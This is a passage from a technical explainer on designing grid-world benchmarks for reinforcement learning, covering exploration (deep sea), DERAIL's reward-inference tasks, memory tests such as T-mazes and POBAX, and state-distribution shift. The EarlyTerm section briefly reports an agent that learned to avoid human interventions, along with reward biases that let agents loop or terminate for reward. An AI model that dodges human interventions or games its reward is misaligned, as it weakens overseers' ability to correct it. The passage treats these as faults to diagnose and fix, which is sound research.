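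Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well. DQN and A2C did not scale to large grids, as the mechanism predicts, while Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew steadily enough that Osband and colleagues expected it to handle grids larger than 50. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value networks and adds a fixed, randomly generated function to each, so their value estimates differ for cells the agent hasn't visited. The agent follows one network for a whole episode, so if that network overestimates the value of a distant cell, the agent keeps heading there instead of changing course at every step. Osband and colleagues call such long-range planning to gain information "deep exploration".

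The comparison between DQN and Bootstrapped DQN is particularly informative because the two performed almost identically on the rest of bsuite, apart from a small difference under noise. A2C's failure on deep sea is harder to interpret. A2C usually scored below both on everything except memory, so poor exploration may be only part of the reason.

Varying the number of networks also tests the mechanism. Bootstrapped DQN couldn't solve the large grids with fewer than 10 networks, but it solved them reliably with 10 or more. Using 30 networks worked little better than using 10. These results fit the explanation, since an agent with fewer networks has fewer guesses about what lies in unvisited cells.

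Researchers still use deep sea to test new exploration methods. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) tested several algorithms at N = 20, running ten seeds of each for 10,000 episodes. DQN never found the reward. Bootstrapped DQN took about 5,210 episodes to learn the task, and Vashishtha's DP-DQN took about 602. Before each episode, DP-DQN generates transitions between random cells, gives them random rewards between 0 and 1, and mixes them with the agent's real experience. These artificial rewards make unvisited cells look promising. When Vashishtha removed the artificial rewards, DP-DQN failed on all ten seeds.

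This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the size of the lead. To invent transitions, DP-DQN needs a list of every possible cell and an idea of how large a reward can be. DQN has neither, and both are much harder to supply in a realistic environment. DP-DQN also solved the 50 × 50 grid in about 1,925 episodes, so its success doesn't depend on a small N.

An agent can still score low on deep sea either because it never reaches the reward or because it reaches the reward but fails to learn from it. Wahab and colleagues separated these causes by removing all rewards and counting how many different cells the agent visited in 10,000 episodes. They compared Bootstrapped DQN with methods that give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The agent gets this bonus only after visiting a state, so the bonus gives it no reason to try an action for the first time. At N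 = 50, two of these methods, RND and ACB, visited about 300 cells quickly and then found few or no new ones.

Bootstrapped DQN visited every cell at N = 30 and N = 35 but not on larger grids. Wahab and colleagues' method, which estimates uncertainty even for actions the agent has never tried, covered all 1,275 cells at N = 50. Covering the grid is a stricter test than finding one route across it, so the result for Bootstrapped DQN doesn't contradict its success in bsuite. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also removes the rewards from a 50 × 50 deep sea to test coverage.

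### Adding a second dial

Deep sea's main parameter changes only the length of the required sequence. A second parameter can introduce another difficulty, but it may also change the best achievable return. *EUBRL* (2025) uses a version of deep sea that reverses each action with a probability of 0.2. If one reversal is enough to miss the reward, as the original rules imply, an agent that always chooses to move right collects it in only 0.8^N of episodes, or about 1% at N = 20. A return close to zero would then be weak evidence of poor exploration, so the designer would have to recalculate the optimal return at every setting and report regret.

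Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) make this kind of control the main aim of *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*. They object that bsuite is limited to discrete actions and doesn't let researchers vary each feature freely. They also object that DERAIL tests different features in different environments. A comparison between two DERAIL tasks can therefore reflect differences other than the features being tested. Their further objection, that DERAIL's optimal policies are unknown, is only partly fair, because Freire and colleagues computed the optimal policy for their discrete tasks and wrote expert policies by hand for the others.

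One way to build a test environment is to start with the optimal policy. A fixed, randomly generated neural network assigns a best action to every state, and the agent receives more reward the closer its action is to the best one. Researchers can separately adjust the number of state and action variables, the complexity of the optimal policy, how often the agent receives rewards, and other features. Because the best action is always known, they can calculate the exact regret at every step.

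A drawback of this design is that the best action earns the same reward in every state, so an agent can ignore where its actions lead without losing any reward. These environments can test whether an agent learns a complicated rule from infrequent rewards, but they don't require the long, all-or-nothing sequence of actions that deep sea does.

### RiskyPath and the assumption of control

DERAIL's RiskyPath task targets an error in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from demonstrations. The method assumes that a demonstrator produces each trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's return. This works when actions fully determine what happens, but it fails when chance is involved, because a demonstrator who chooses a risky action can't control whether it succeeds.

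RiskyPath has four states. From the start, a safe action leads to an intermediate state and then to the goal, which has a reward of 1. A risky action leads directly to the goal half the time and to a state with a reward of −100 the other half. Counting each reward once, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky action is worth (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5 on average.

The goal gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends, so a successful gamble, which arrives a step sooner, returns 1 more than the safe route. This extra reward is why the flawed method prefers the gamble. If the safe route returns G, its weight is exp(G). The successful gamble has weight exp(G + 1), halved because it happens half the time. The losing trajectory adds almost nothing, since exp(−100) is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Ignoring detours, the method favours the gamble by ½e to 1, or about 1.36 to 1, and would do the same if the loss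 were ten times as large.

The test's designer could vary the probability of losing. By the same calculation, the flawed method favours the gamble until that probability exceeds 63%, whereas a method that averages over chance correctly would reject it above 1%. This range is wide, so the probability doesn't need fine tuning.

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a later version of the method, corrects how the original handles chance. The original should therefore perform poorly on RiskyPath and the later version should perform well, and the results matched this prediction. The other algorithms in the study, which judge individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories, also avoided the problem.

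### EarlyTerm and rewards with a fixed sign

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− target a fault in how some imitation-learning algorithms handle the end of an episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified the fault in adversarial imitation learning. These algorithms train a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The discriminator's output D is high for actions that look like the expert's, and the algorithm converts D into a reward for the learner.

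One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Many programs also assign a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. Under the positive formula, an agent that ends the episode gives up all further reward, so it learns to keep going. Under the negative formula, it avoids further penalties by ending the episode as soon as possible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

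Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive-reward case with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. They give D as 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and close to 0 for the move back. With a reward of −log(1 − D), natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 1.78 and the longer route about 2.44. The agent therefore earns more by looping, although the expert never loops. To fix this, they also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of setting it to zero.

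Freire and colleagues turned this example into two tasks. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or leave early for a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, where the best policy is to stay as long as possible, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, where the best policy is to leave at the first opportunity.

| Learned reward | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
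|---|---|---|
| Always positive | Passes | Fails |
| Always negative | Fails | Passes |
| Correct | Passes | Passes |

On either task alone, an algorithm could get a perfect score without learning anything from the expert. This can also happen on standard benchmarks. An episode of Mountain Car ends when the car reaches the goal, so a reward that is always negative encourages the agent to get there. In cart-pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a reward that is always positive encourages the agent to keep it upright. The documentation of imitation, a library of imitation-learning algorithms, warns users about environments with variable episode lengths and gives these two as examples.

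The problem also appears when a person can stop the agent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert's intervention ended the episode. The agent learned to avoid interventions even when the reward added by fine-tuning was always zero, and its success rate on the task collapsed. Treating the intervention as an interruption and still counting the estimated value of the next state removes the penalty built into ending the episode.

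### What DERAIL found

Freire and colleagues tested six methods that learn from demonstrations or preferences, several in more than one version. They also trained PPO on the true rewards as a reference, which helps separate faults in the inferred reward from faults in learning the policy. They ran each algorithm with 15 seeds for 500,000 steps and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1.

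EarlyTerm exposed opposite biases in three implementations of GAIL, a widely used adversarial method. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who used only one implementation might have attributed its bias to GAIL itself.

The implementations also differed on other tasks. One implementation of AIRL, a related method, came close to the expert on Parabola, a task in which the agent traces a curve with continuous actions, while another did worse than random. One of the GAIL implementations also scored well below the other two on four tasks. Freire and colleagues mostly left the settings at their default values, so some of these gaps might disappear with tuning. The EarlyTerm results are more conclusive because they show the exact pattern expected from a known mechanism.

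The twin tasks also exposed a different fault in preference learning. The tested implementation compared segments of equal length, and in EarlyTerm all such segments have the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the learned reward kept its random starting values. Some seeds matched the expert by luck, and others did no better than a random policy.

### Tracing a fault in preference learning

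Branching, DERAIL's exploration task, closely resembles the row of junctions. The agent must choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, and any mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. Algorithms that learn from demonstrations generally did well, because they only had to copy the route. The preference-learning algorithm scored lower, because it had to find the goal itself before anyone could express a preference for it.

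With ten steps per episode, 500,000 steps allow 50,000 episodes, and a random agent would reach the goal in about 49 of them. An algorithm that fails on Branching has therefore probably stopped acting randomly too soon, or has seen too few successes to change its reward estimate. Branching also lacks one of deep sea's safeguards. Branching's published rules make the same action correct at every junction, so a network that happens to favour that action has an advantage.

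In a second task, NoisyObs, the agent must walk to the centre of a grid while its observations include irrelevant random numbers. Although more of these numbers should make the task harder, the preference-learning algorithm had a higher average return with 50 than with 5. Its average return then fell with 500. With 5, its results varied widely between seeds.

Freire and colleagues suspected that the algorithm was comparing too narrow a range of behaviour. The trajectories it compares come from its current policy, which it is also training to maximise the reward predicted so far. Suppose the agent reaches an excellent state for the first time. The reward model has no data there, so its prediction is essentially random and probably lower than its prediction for a fairly good state it has already been trained on. The policy then learns to avoid the excellent state, and the algorithm gets no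 further comparisons that could correct the mistake. Noise in the observations could help by making the agent's behaviour more varied.

They tried three changes, each meant to widen the range of trajectories that the algorithm compares:

| Change | What improved | What got worse or stayed weak |
|---|---|---|
| Slower policy learning, so that the policy stays random for longer | NoisyObs, and Branching modestly | Results were less consistent than with random actions |
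| Random actions 10% of the time when collecting trajectories for comparison | NoisyObs, Branching and LargestSum | No clear loss: returns were similar or higher on every task |
| A bonus for behaviour that is rare among the comparisons | NoisyObs, Branching and LargestSum | Performed poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal |

In LargestSum, the agent must decide which half of a long list of numbers has the larger sum. In ProcGoal, it must walk to a nearby goal from a random position in a large grid. Freire and colleagues suggest that the bonus made the agent explore too much in tasks with so many states that there is always something new to see.

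Three different ways of increasing variety all helped on Branching, which supports the explanation. They don't fully establish it, because each change also affects other parts of training. A more direct test would be to count the distinct states among the compared trajectories before and after each change.

Researchers now isolate and repair weaknesses in language-model agents in a similar way. *TRACE* (2026) identifies capabilities that an agent lacks, such as finding the right customer record or the relevant file in a program. It then generates a synthetic environment for each missing capability and trains the agent there. The rewards are easier to interpret than those of the full task because each depends on one capability. After an agent trains in one of these environments, however, a high score there no longer shows that the capability carries over to other tasks, so the designer needs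 a separate test.

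## Building partial observability into a grid world

A designer can turn almost any grid world into a memory test by changing only what the agent observes. The test is useful only if the agent can recover the missing information from its history and that information affects which action is best. The four-cell corridor fails the second condition because moving right is best in every cell.

### Ways to hide information

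| What the designer hides | Example | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside a limited field of view | The agent sees only the six cells in front of it | Look around and remember what it has passed |
| The difference between two cells | Two junctions have identical walls | Work out where it is from the route it took |
| A cue, after the first step | A coloured tile at the start shows which exit has the reward | Store the cue until it matters |
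| The true value behind a noisy sensor | The sensor sometimes reports the wrong colour | Combine several readings |
| A variable that changes only at reset | One of two doors is locked for the whole episode | Try a door and remember the result |

Andrea Baisero and Sammie Katt's gym-gridverse library, released in 2021, includes observation functions that limit the agent's view. A designer can choose whether walls block the view, or let the agent see only what lies in its direct line of sight. A wider view doesn't always reveal the whole state, since a closed box still hides its contents. Baisero and Katt point out that the "fully observable" option in MiniGrid, an older library, extends the agent's range without giving it the full state. A designer who used that option as the full-information baseline could underestimate the value of the hidden information.

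Sensor noise requires the agent to weigh evidence. In RockSample, a standard planning problem, a rover on a grid must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, using a sensor that is less reliable from farther away. In the version that Tao and colleagues use, a reading from distance d is correct with probability ½(1 + 2^(−d/D)), where D is the largest possible distance. The sensor is always right at distance 0 and right 75% of the time at distance D. If its errors are independent, the majority of three readings from distance D is right 84% of the time. The rover can therefore gain accuracy by remembering readings or by moving closer.

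An agent is shown a cue, but it has to discover the value of a variable that changes only at reset. An agent that never tries either door has nothing to remember, so a low score may reflect poor exploration rather than poor memory. Showing a cue automatically on the first step rules out that explanation.

### Two identical cells that need opposite actions

Suppose a corridor has three cells, with the goal in the middle. The agent starts at the left or right end with equal probability and observes only that it has not reached the goal. It must move right from the left end and left from the right end. A move into the wall leaves it in place, every step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps.

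A deterministic memoryless policy must choose the same action at both ends, so it fails from one of them. Always moving right reaches the goal in one step from the left end but never reaches it from the right end, for an average return of (−1 − 20)/2 = −10.5. An agent that chooses its direction by coin toss at every step needs two steps on average from either end. An agent with memory can move right once and then, if it hasn't reached the goal, move left.

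| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always right, or always left | −10.5 |
| Coin toss at every step | −2 |
| Right once, then left (needs memory) | −1.5 |
| Correct move every time (needs the full state) | −1 |

Randomising gains 8.5 points in this corridor and memory adds only another 0.5, so the corridor is a poor test of memory. It could also mislead anyone comparing algorithms, because A2C could learn to randomise without memory but DQN, which normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, could not.

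*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses an equally small example to prove that confusing two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount. Two states look the same, but the correct action is A in one and B in the other. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves it in place. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy based on the true state has a return of 10. The best deterministic memoryless policy receives 1 once and then −1 forever, for a return of −8. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives an expected return of 0. Alternating between them gives at least 8, because only the first action can be wrong, but the agent must remember its last action. All of these returns are proportional to R.

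Hidden states also distort value estimates. Suppose two cells each lead to a different cell, and those next two cells look alike but only one leads to a reward. An algorithm that bootstraps from the next observation assigns the first two cells the same value, although one is worth more. Singh and colleagues also found that Q-learning's estimates in such tasks depend on the policy the agent follows while learning, so a memoryless Q-learning agent may score below the best memoryless policy.

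According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, although basic Q-learning often does poorly. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But in a grid of a few cells, a designer can search for that policy directly and use it as a reference.

### The T-maze: one bit, N steps later

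A designer can make randomising useless by giving the agent a cue and one final choice. In a T-maze, the agent sees a cue at the start, travels down a corridor and turns left or right at a junction. Only the turn that matches the cue earns the reward. The layout comes from neuroscience, and Bram Bakker used it in 2001 to test recurrent networks in reinforcement learning.

The version in bsuite, called memory length, removes the walking. At each step t of an N-step episode, the agent observes a context cₜ and a clock, t/N. The context is −1 or +1 with equal probability on the first step and 0 afterwards. The agent chooses −1 or +1 at every step, but only its last choice affects the reward, which is +1 if that choice matches the first context and −1 if it doesn't.

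At N = 1, the agent sees the cue while it chooses, so it needs no memory. For larger N, the final observation is always a context of 0 and a clock of 1. Every memoryless policy, deterministic or random, is then right half the time and has an average return of 0, while an agent that remembers the cue can get 1.

Osband and colleagues ran their agents for 10,000 episodes at lengths from 1 to 100. They counted a run as a success if its average regret was less than 75% of a random policy's. A random policy has a regret of 1, so an agent needed an average return above 0.25, which meant choosing correctly in more than 62.5% of episodes.

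DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, which had no memory, learned nothing beyond N = 1. Bootstrapped DQN's strength in exploration did not help here. The A2C agent, which had a recurrent network, performed well up to about N = 30, then dropped sharply to chance.

The drop shows where the agent failed but not why. A recurrent network learns by passing an error signal backward through earlier steps. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) explains that programmers often limit how many steps back the signal travels to save computation. If that limit is shorter than the corridor, the error at the junction never reaches the step that displayed the cue. A designer should vary the limit before concluding that the network cannot remember the cue for that long.

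### Longer corridors and changing cues

Agents have since solved much longer T-mazes. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which the agent walks through the maze and receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule. Agents with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, began to fail at 250 steps, while those with a transformer, a network that can refer back directly to stored observations, solved every length up to 1,500.

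*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trains recurrent networks to imitate an expert, without rewards. In one version with a one-bit cue, all eight seeds retained the cue in corridors of 5 and 10 cells. Seven did so at 20 cells, three at 40 and five at 80. A recurrent network can therefore fail in long corridors even when it doesn't have to explore or learn from rewards. Eight seeds are too few to show whether 40 cells are harder than 80.

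An agent may also need to replace what it has stored. In the Endless T-Maze of Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, each corridor begins with a new cue that makes the previous one obsolete. (A misleading tile partway along a T-maze would pose the opposite problem, because the agent would have to ignore the newer signal.) They tested corridors of a fixed length and corridors of random length, with ten seeds per agent. These are the shares of episodes that agents completed without error when the longest corridor had five cells:

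| Agent's memory | 1 turn, fixed length | 10 turns, fixed length | 1 turn, random length | 10 turns, random length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FFM, whose stored traces fade over time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| GTrXL, a transformer | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

FFM's results show why a designer should vary the corridor's length. If the length is fixed, an agent can succeed with a memory that works only for that timing.

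The transformer, GTrXL, was at chance on a single turn but completed ten turns in 61% of episodes, where guessing would succeed about once in a thousand, so its results don't show that transformers cannot store a bit. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that transformers train unreliably when rewards are rare. This could help explain why their results differ from those of Ni and colleagues, whose T-maze penalises wrong moves immediately, although the two studies also used different transformers and learning algorithms.

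With random lengths, the memoryless agent's success on one turn fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Guessing at the junction should still be right half the time, so something besides remembering the cue probably became harder.

Newer results suggest that the random-length version is now too easy for the best agents. In *ALER* (2026), the new ALER method and S5, another network with memory, succeeded in every episode in all eight configurations. The LSTM did so in seven and had a success rate of 0.98 in the eighth. To tell these agents apart, a designer would need longer corridors, more turns or cues with more than one bit.

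### Checking that the hidden information matters

A designer can calculate the value of memory in a T-maze, but not in a larger environment. Tao and colleagues propose an experimental check called memory improvability. The designer trains the same learner on the partial observations and on fuller ones, keeping the network size and other settings as similar as possible. The environment passes only if the learner scores clearly higher with the fuller observations. An agent with memory should then be able to close some of that gap.

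They illustrate the levels of information with Battleship on a 5 × 5 board, where the agent fires at hidden ships:

| Level | What the agent observes |
|---|---|
| Partial | Whether its last shot hit |
| Perfect memory | Every earlier hit and miss, marked on the board |
| Full state | Every earlier hit and miss, and the ships' positions |

Perfect memory is a fairer target than full sight of the state, because memory can't reveal a ship the agent hasn't hit. The same distinction applies in the three-cell corridor, where an agent with memory can achieve −1.5 but only an agent that sees the state can achieve −1.

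The difference is large on the 10 × 10 board in POBAX, the benchmark suite built around this check. The four ships cover 14 cells, each shot gives a reward of −1, and sinking every ship gives 100. An agent that saw the ships would need 14 shots and score about 86. An agent that fired at random without repeats would need about 94 shots on average and score about 6. Tao and colleagues take their upper reference score from a strong policy that uses only past hits and misses, so a good agent with memory could reach it. The software also blocks repeated shots, so no agent needs memory to avoid them, which should narrow the gap.

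Popular tests can fail this check. In many of the simulated robot tasks, recurrent agents with partial information beat memoryless agents that saw everything. In a maze task, performance generally improved when Tao and colleagues used 256 parallel environments instead of 64, with the same total number of steps. On a walking robot that observed only velocities, widening the network from 32 to 64 units raised scores, and widening it again to 256 raised them by a smaller amount. A new memory method that also used a wider network could therefore appear to remember better than it did.

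Two measures from Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, help explain the surprising robot results. POPGym Arcade provides each game in a fully observable and a partially observable version that are otherwise the same. The "observability gap" is the return that an agent with memory loses when it moves from the full to the partial version. The "memory bias" is the change in return from adding memory on the full version, where nothing is hidden. It follows that:

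return with memory, partial version = return without memory, full version + memory bias − observability gap

When a recurrent agent with partial information beats a memoryless agent with full information, the memory bias must be positive and larger than the gap. The recurrent network then helps for some reason other than recovering hidden information, such as being easier to train on that task.

In POPGym Arcade, the average memory bias was negative for every type of memory, so adding memory generally made agents worse when they didn't need it. Two of the networks, GDN and MinGRU, had almost identical returns on the partially observable versions, 0.469 and 0.471. GDN's observability gap was 0.090 smaller than MinGRU's, but its memory bias was 0.091 more negative. GDN recovered hidden information better, but its memory bias cancelled the advantage, which a ranking by return would not show.

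### POBAX's categories and results

Tao and colleagues sort hidden information into eight categories. Five correspond closely to the devices available in a grid:

- visual occlusion, where distance or objects block the view
- spatial uncertainty, where the agent must work out its position
- uncertainty about objects, which includes the T-maze's hidden reward
- noisy state features
- changes between episodes, such as a new goal position

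The others are missing positions or velocities, opponents with unknown policies, and "needle in a haystack" tasks, in which the agent must memorise an arbitrary sequence. POBAX leaves out opponents because they have their own benchmarks, and needle-in-a-haystack tasks because they test only the length of memory. That is sensible for a broad benchmark, but a designer who wants to isolate memory length may want a needle-in-a-haystack task. Tao and colleagues also warn that noise can be a weak test, since memoryless agents do well on noisy versions of cart-pole. They recommend the T-maze as a first check that a memory algorithm works at all.

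Tao and colleagues tested three algorithms with 30 seeds each: PPO with a recurrent network, PPO with a transformer, and recurrent PPO with an extra training signal called the λ-discrepancy. This signal compares two value estimates, one of which relies less on bootstrapping. The two should agree when nothing is hidden. All three algorithms beat the memoryless agent and fell short of the agent with more information. Tao and colleagues excluded the largest of three mazes because it also posed a hard exploration problem.

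The earlier POPGym benchmark had suggested that memory didn't help on Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute their different result to tuning, because they searched for good settings for each algorithm while many earlier studies kept the defaults. So when a learner with more information does no better than one with less, the cause may be its poor tuning rather than an unsuitable environment.

Some of POBAX's comparisons change the network as well as the information the agent receives. On RockSample, the agent with perfect memory had a recurrent network, while the agent with partial observations had a memoryless one. The gap between them therefore reflects both the information and the network, the same confounder that Tao and colleagues found in the robot tasks. They also used recurrent networks for the full-state agents on POBAX's two masked robot tasks, but they had already found a gap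 there in an earlier experiment with memoryless networks. A stricter check would train both types of network on both sets of observations.

### Leaks, short histories and delayed credit

A cue leaks if some trace of it remains in later observations. In a corridor two cells wide, a memoryless agent could walk along the upper row after one cue and the lower row after the other, then turn according to its row. Many agents also receive their previous action as an input. In bsuite's T-maze, that input would let a memoryless policy solve every length by choosing the action that matches the cue and then repeating its previous action until the end. The published observations prevent this because they contain only the context and the clock.

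A similar shortcut probably explains why Ni and colleagues, in their survey of memory tasks, estimate that the best policy for Repeat First needs only two steps of memory. The agent must keep reporting the first item it saw, in episodes of up to 831 steps, but if its last answer was correct, it can give the same answer again. To detect leaks, a designer can train a memoryless agent on exactly the inputs that the memory agent receives. If it beats the best score calculated for a policy without the cue, the inputs still reveal the cue.

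Some tasks hide information that the agent can work out from its last two observations. If a designer hides the velocity in Mountain Car, the agent can recover it by subtracting the previous position from the current one, except when the car hits the wall. Ni and colleagues estimate that simulated robot tasks with hidden velocities need just two steps of memory. Such tasks cannot test whether an agent remembers anything for longer than that.

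Many agents without a recurrent network receive a stack of recent observations, often four in Atari games. Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate that in a T-maze with a corridor of length L, the stack must hold L + 2 observations, although only the cue and the junction matter. They propose letting the agent learn which observation to discard, so that a stack of two is enough at any length. Agents with ordinary stacks of two and four observations are useful baselines for a test of long memory. If they match a recurrent agent, the task needs only a short memory.

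A long corridor can also confuse memory with credit assignment. Ni and colleagues define a policy's memory length as the number of recent steps on which its actions depend. They define the credit-assignment length as the number of steps before the best action now produces a higher total reward than the alternatives. With T as the length of the episode, they estimate these lengths for several tasks:

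| Task | Memory length | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| bsuite, memory length | T | 1 |
| bsuite, umbrella length (an early choice matters at the end) | 1 | T |
| Bakker's T-maze of 2001 | T | T |
| Passive T-maze | T | 1 |
| Active T-maze | T | T |

Ni and colleagues designed the last two. In the passive version, the agent starts on the cell that displays the cue, and every wrong move along the corridor brings an immediate penalty. In the active version, the cue is one cell to the left of the start. Stepping left to read it brings no benefit until the final turn, so the agent must connect a reward at the end with its first action.

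The transformer had solved the passive maze at 1,500 steps, but after this one-cell change it failed the active maze at 250, as did the LSTM. The transformer could store the cue for that long and still reached the junction, so it probably failed because it did not learn the value of fetching the cue. A researcher who tested only the active maze might have blamed the transformer's memory.

Lengthening even a passive corridor can change the score for reasons unrelated to memory. In POBAX's T-maze, an agent that never makes a mistake gets a discounted return of 4γ^(N+1) in a corridor of length N. With γ = 0.99, this return falls from 3.58 at N = 10 to 1.45 at N = 100. Reporting the share of correct turns, or regret at each length, avoids this problem.

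Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, object more generally that masking variables or enlarging a task changes more than the demand on memory. They instead keep the original task and make each observation a weighted mixture of current and past states, which an agent with memory can learn to undo. As they strengthened the mixing in a simple prediction task, performance fell steadily, though the trend was weaker on cart-pole. In a separate setting, they delayed the rewards without hiding the state, which is also possible in the configurable testbed MDP Playground. There, the agents with memory did no better than the memoryless ones.

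## Building a state-distribution shift into a grid world

An agent that sees the whole grid can still fail when testing takes it to states that it rarely or never met in training. To test for this weakness, a designer needs a measure of which states a policy visits. The state distribution of a policy gives the share of its time that it spends in each state:

d(s) = expected steps in state s ÷ expected steps in an episode

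In the four-cell corridor, an agent following "always right" spends one step in each of cells 1, 2 and 3, so each cell has a share of 1/3. An agent following the coin toss spends an average of 6 of its 12 steps in cell 1, 4 in cell 2 and 2 in cell 3, for shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The state distribution differs even though the corridor is the same. A state-distribution shift can arise because the environment changes between training and testing, or because the agent's own errors take it to unfamiliar states.

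### How small errors compound

Suppose an algorithm copies an expert's policy from demonstrations and, in states the expert visited, chooses a wrong action with probability ε per step. The demonstrations cover no other states, so in the worst case the copy never recovers from its first error and loses one unit of reward at that step and every later one.

In an episode of T steps, the probability that the first error comes at step t is at most ε, and that error costs T − t + 1. Adding up the steps gives

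expected loss ≤ ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

The loss can therefore grow on the order of εT², while isolated mistakes that each add one unit of loss would total only εT. With ε = 0.01, the exact worst-case loss is about 0.53 over 10 steps and 37 over 100, so an episode ten times as long has about 70 times the loss.

Collecting corrections changes this bound. The learner acts, the expert labels the right action in each state the learner reaches, and the algorithm retrains on the old and new examples together. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced a method of this kind, DAgger, in 2011. ε is now the error rate on the states the learner reaches. Suppose a wrong action adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each step then adds at most εu to the expected loss, so the total is at most uεT. With u = 3, ε = 0.01 and T = 100,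 the bound is 3.

The improvement depends on u. If one wrong step ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the bound is again of order εT². The learner must also reach the same error rate on a wider range of states, which may be harder than matching the expert on a single path.

A grid world can show the difference between an agent that recovers from its mistakes and one that doesn't. The expert walks along the middle row of a corridor three cells wide, so the demonstrations never include the outer rows. A copied policy may make no errors on this easy path, so the designer sets the error rate directly by replacing the agent's action in the middle row with a random sideways step with probability ε. If the agent can't find its way back, the number of steps it spends outside the middle row grows roughly with the square of the episode length T, as long as εT is small. If it steps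 straight back, the number grows in proportion to T. Filling the outer rows with lava would make every slip fatal, so corrections could no longer teach the agent to recover.

### Five parts of the environment that can shift

When the environment does change, the designer should specify which part of it changes and when. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r:

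p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can shift. The state factor is a separate source only at the start of an episode, because later states follow from the dynamics. The table shows how they changed each part of a grid world:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | The agent starts on the bottom side | It starts on the right side |
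| Observations | The agent sees the cells around it | The same view, displaced by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | The agent compares exact action scores | It compares scores rounded to fixed steps |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Rewards | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

A change between training and testing measures how well a finished policy generalises, while one during learning measures how well the algorithm adapts. A study can combine the two. None of the 11 earlier studies that Wibowo and colleagues classify changes the observation function or the policy's implementation.

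Under their definition, a shift requires a change in the rules that generate the interaction. If obstacles always move one cell per step, there is no shift, even though the grid looks different at every step, but changing the rule to two cells per step is a shift. A copied policy's drift off the expert's path doesn't count, because they treat a mismatch in visited states as a possible effect of a shift or of ordinary learning.

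That is narrower than defining shift by the state distribution, but it can also include changes that leave the state distribution the same. For example, changing the rewards has no effect on which states a frozen policy visits. A designer should therefore record both the rule that changed and the resulting state visits.

Observations alone may not reveal a shift. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time both times. The agent can discover the change only by moving and seeing its movements reversed.

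### A shift at episode 250

Wibowo and colleagues tested all five changes in a 30 × 30 grid with one target and ten obstacles. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO for 400 episodes with five seeds each. They introduced the change after episode 250 and let the agents keep learning. Just before the change, DQN had a success rate of about 0.96, A2C 0.81 and PPO 0.73. The table gives the lowest success rate after the change, followed by the rate at episode 400. Each rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes.

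| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 0.29, then 0.48 | 0.58, then 0.81 | 0.33, then 0.62 |
| Observations | 0.17, then 0.61 | 0.33, then 0.65 | 0.54, then 0.90 |
| Policy implementation | 0.72, then 0.77 | 0.76, then 0.78 | 0.75, then 0.83 |
| Dynamics | 0.66, then 0.91 | 0.41, then 0.44 | 0.29, then 0.40 |
| Rewards | 0.46, then 0.68 | 0.53, then 0.61 | 0.50, then 0.62 |

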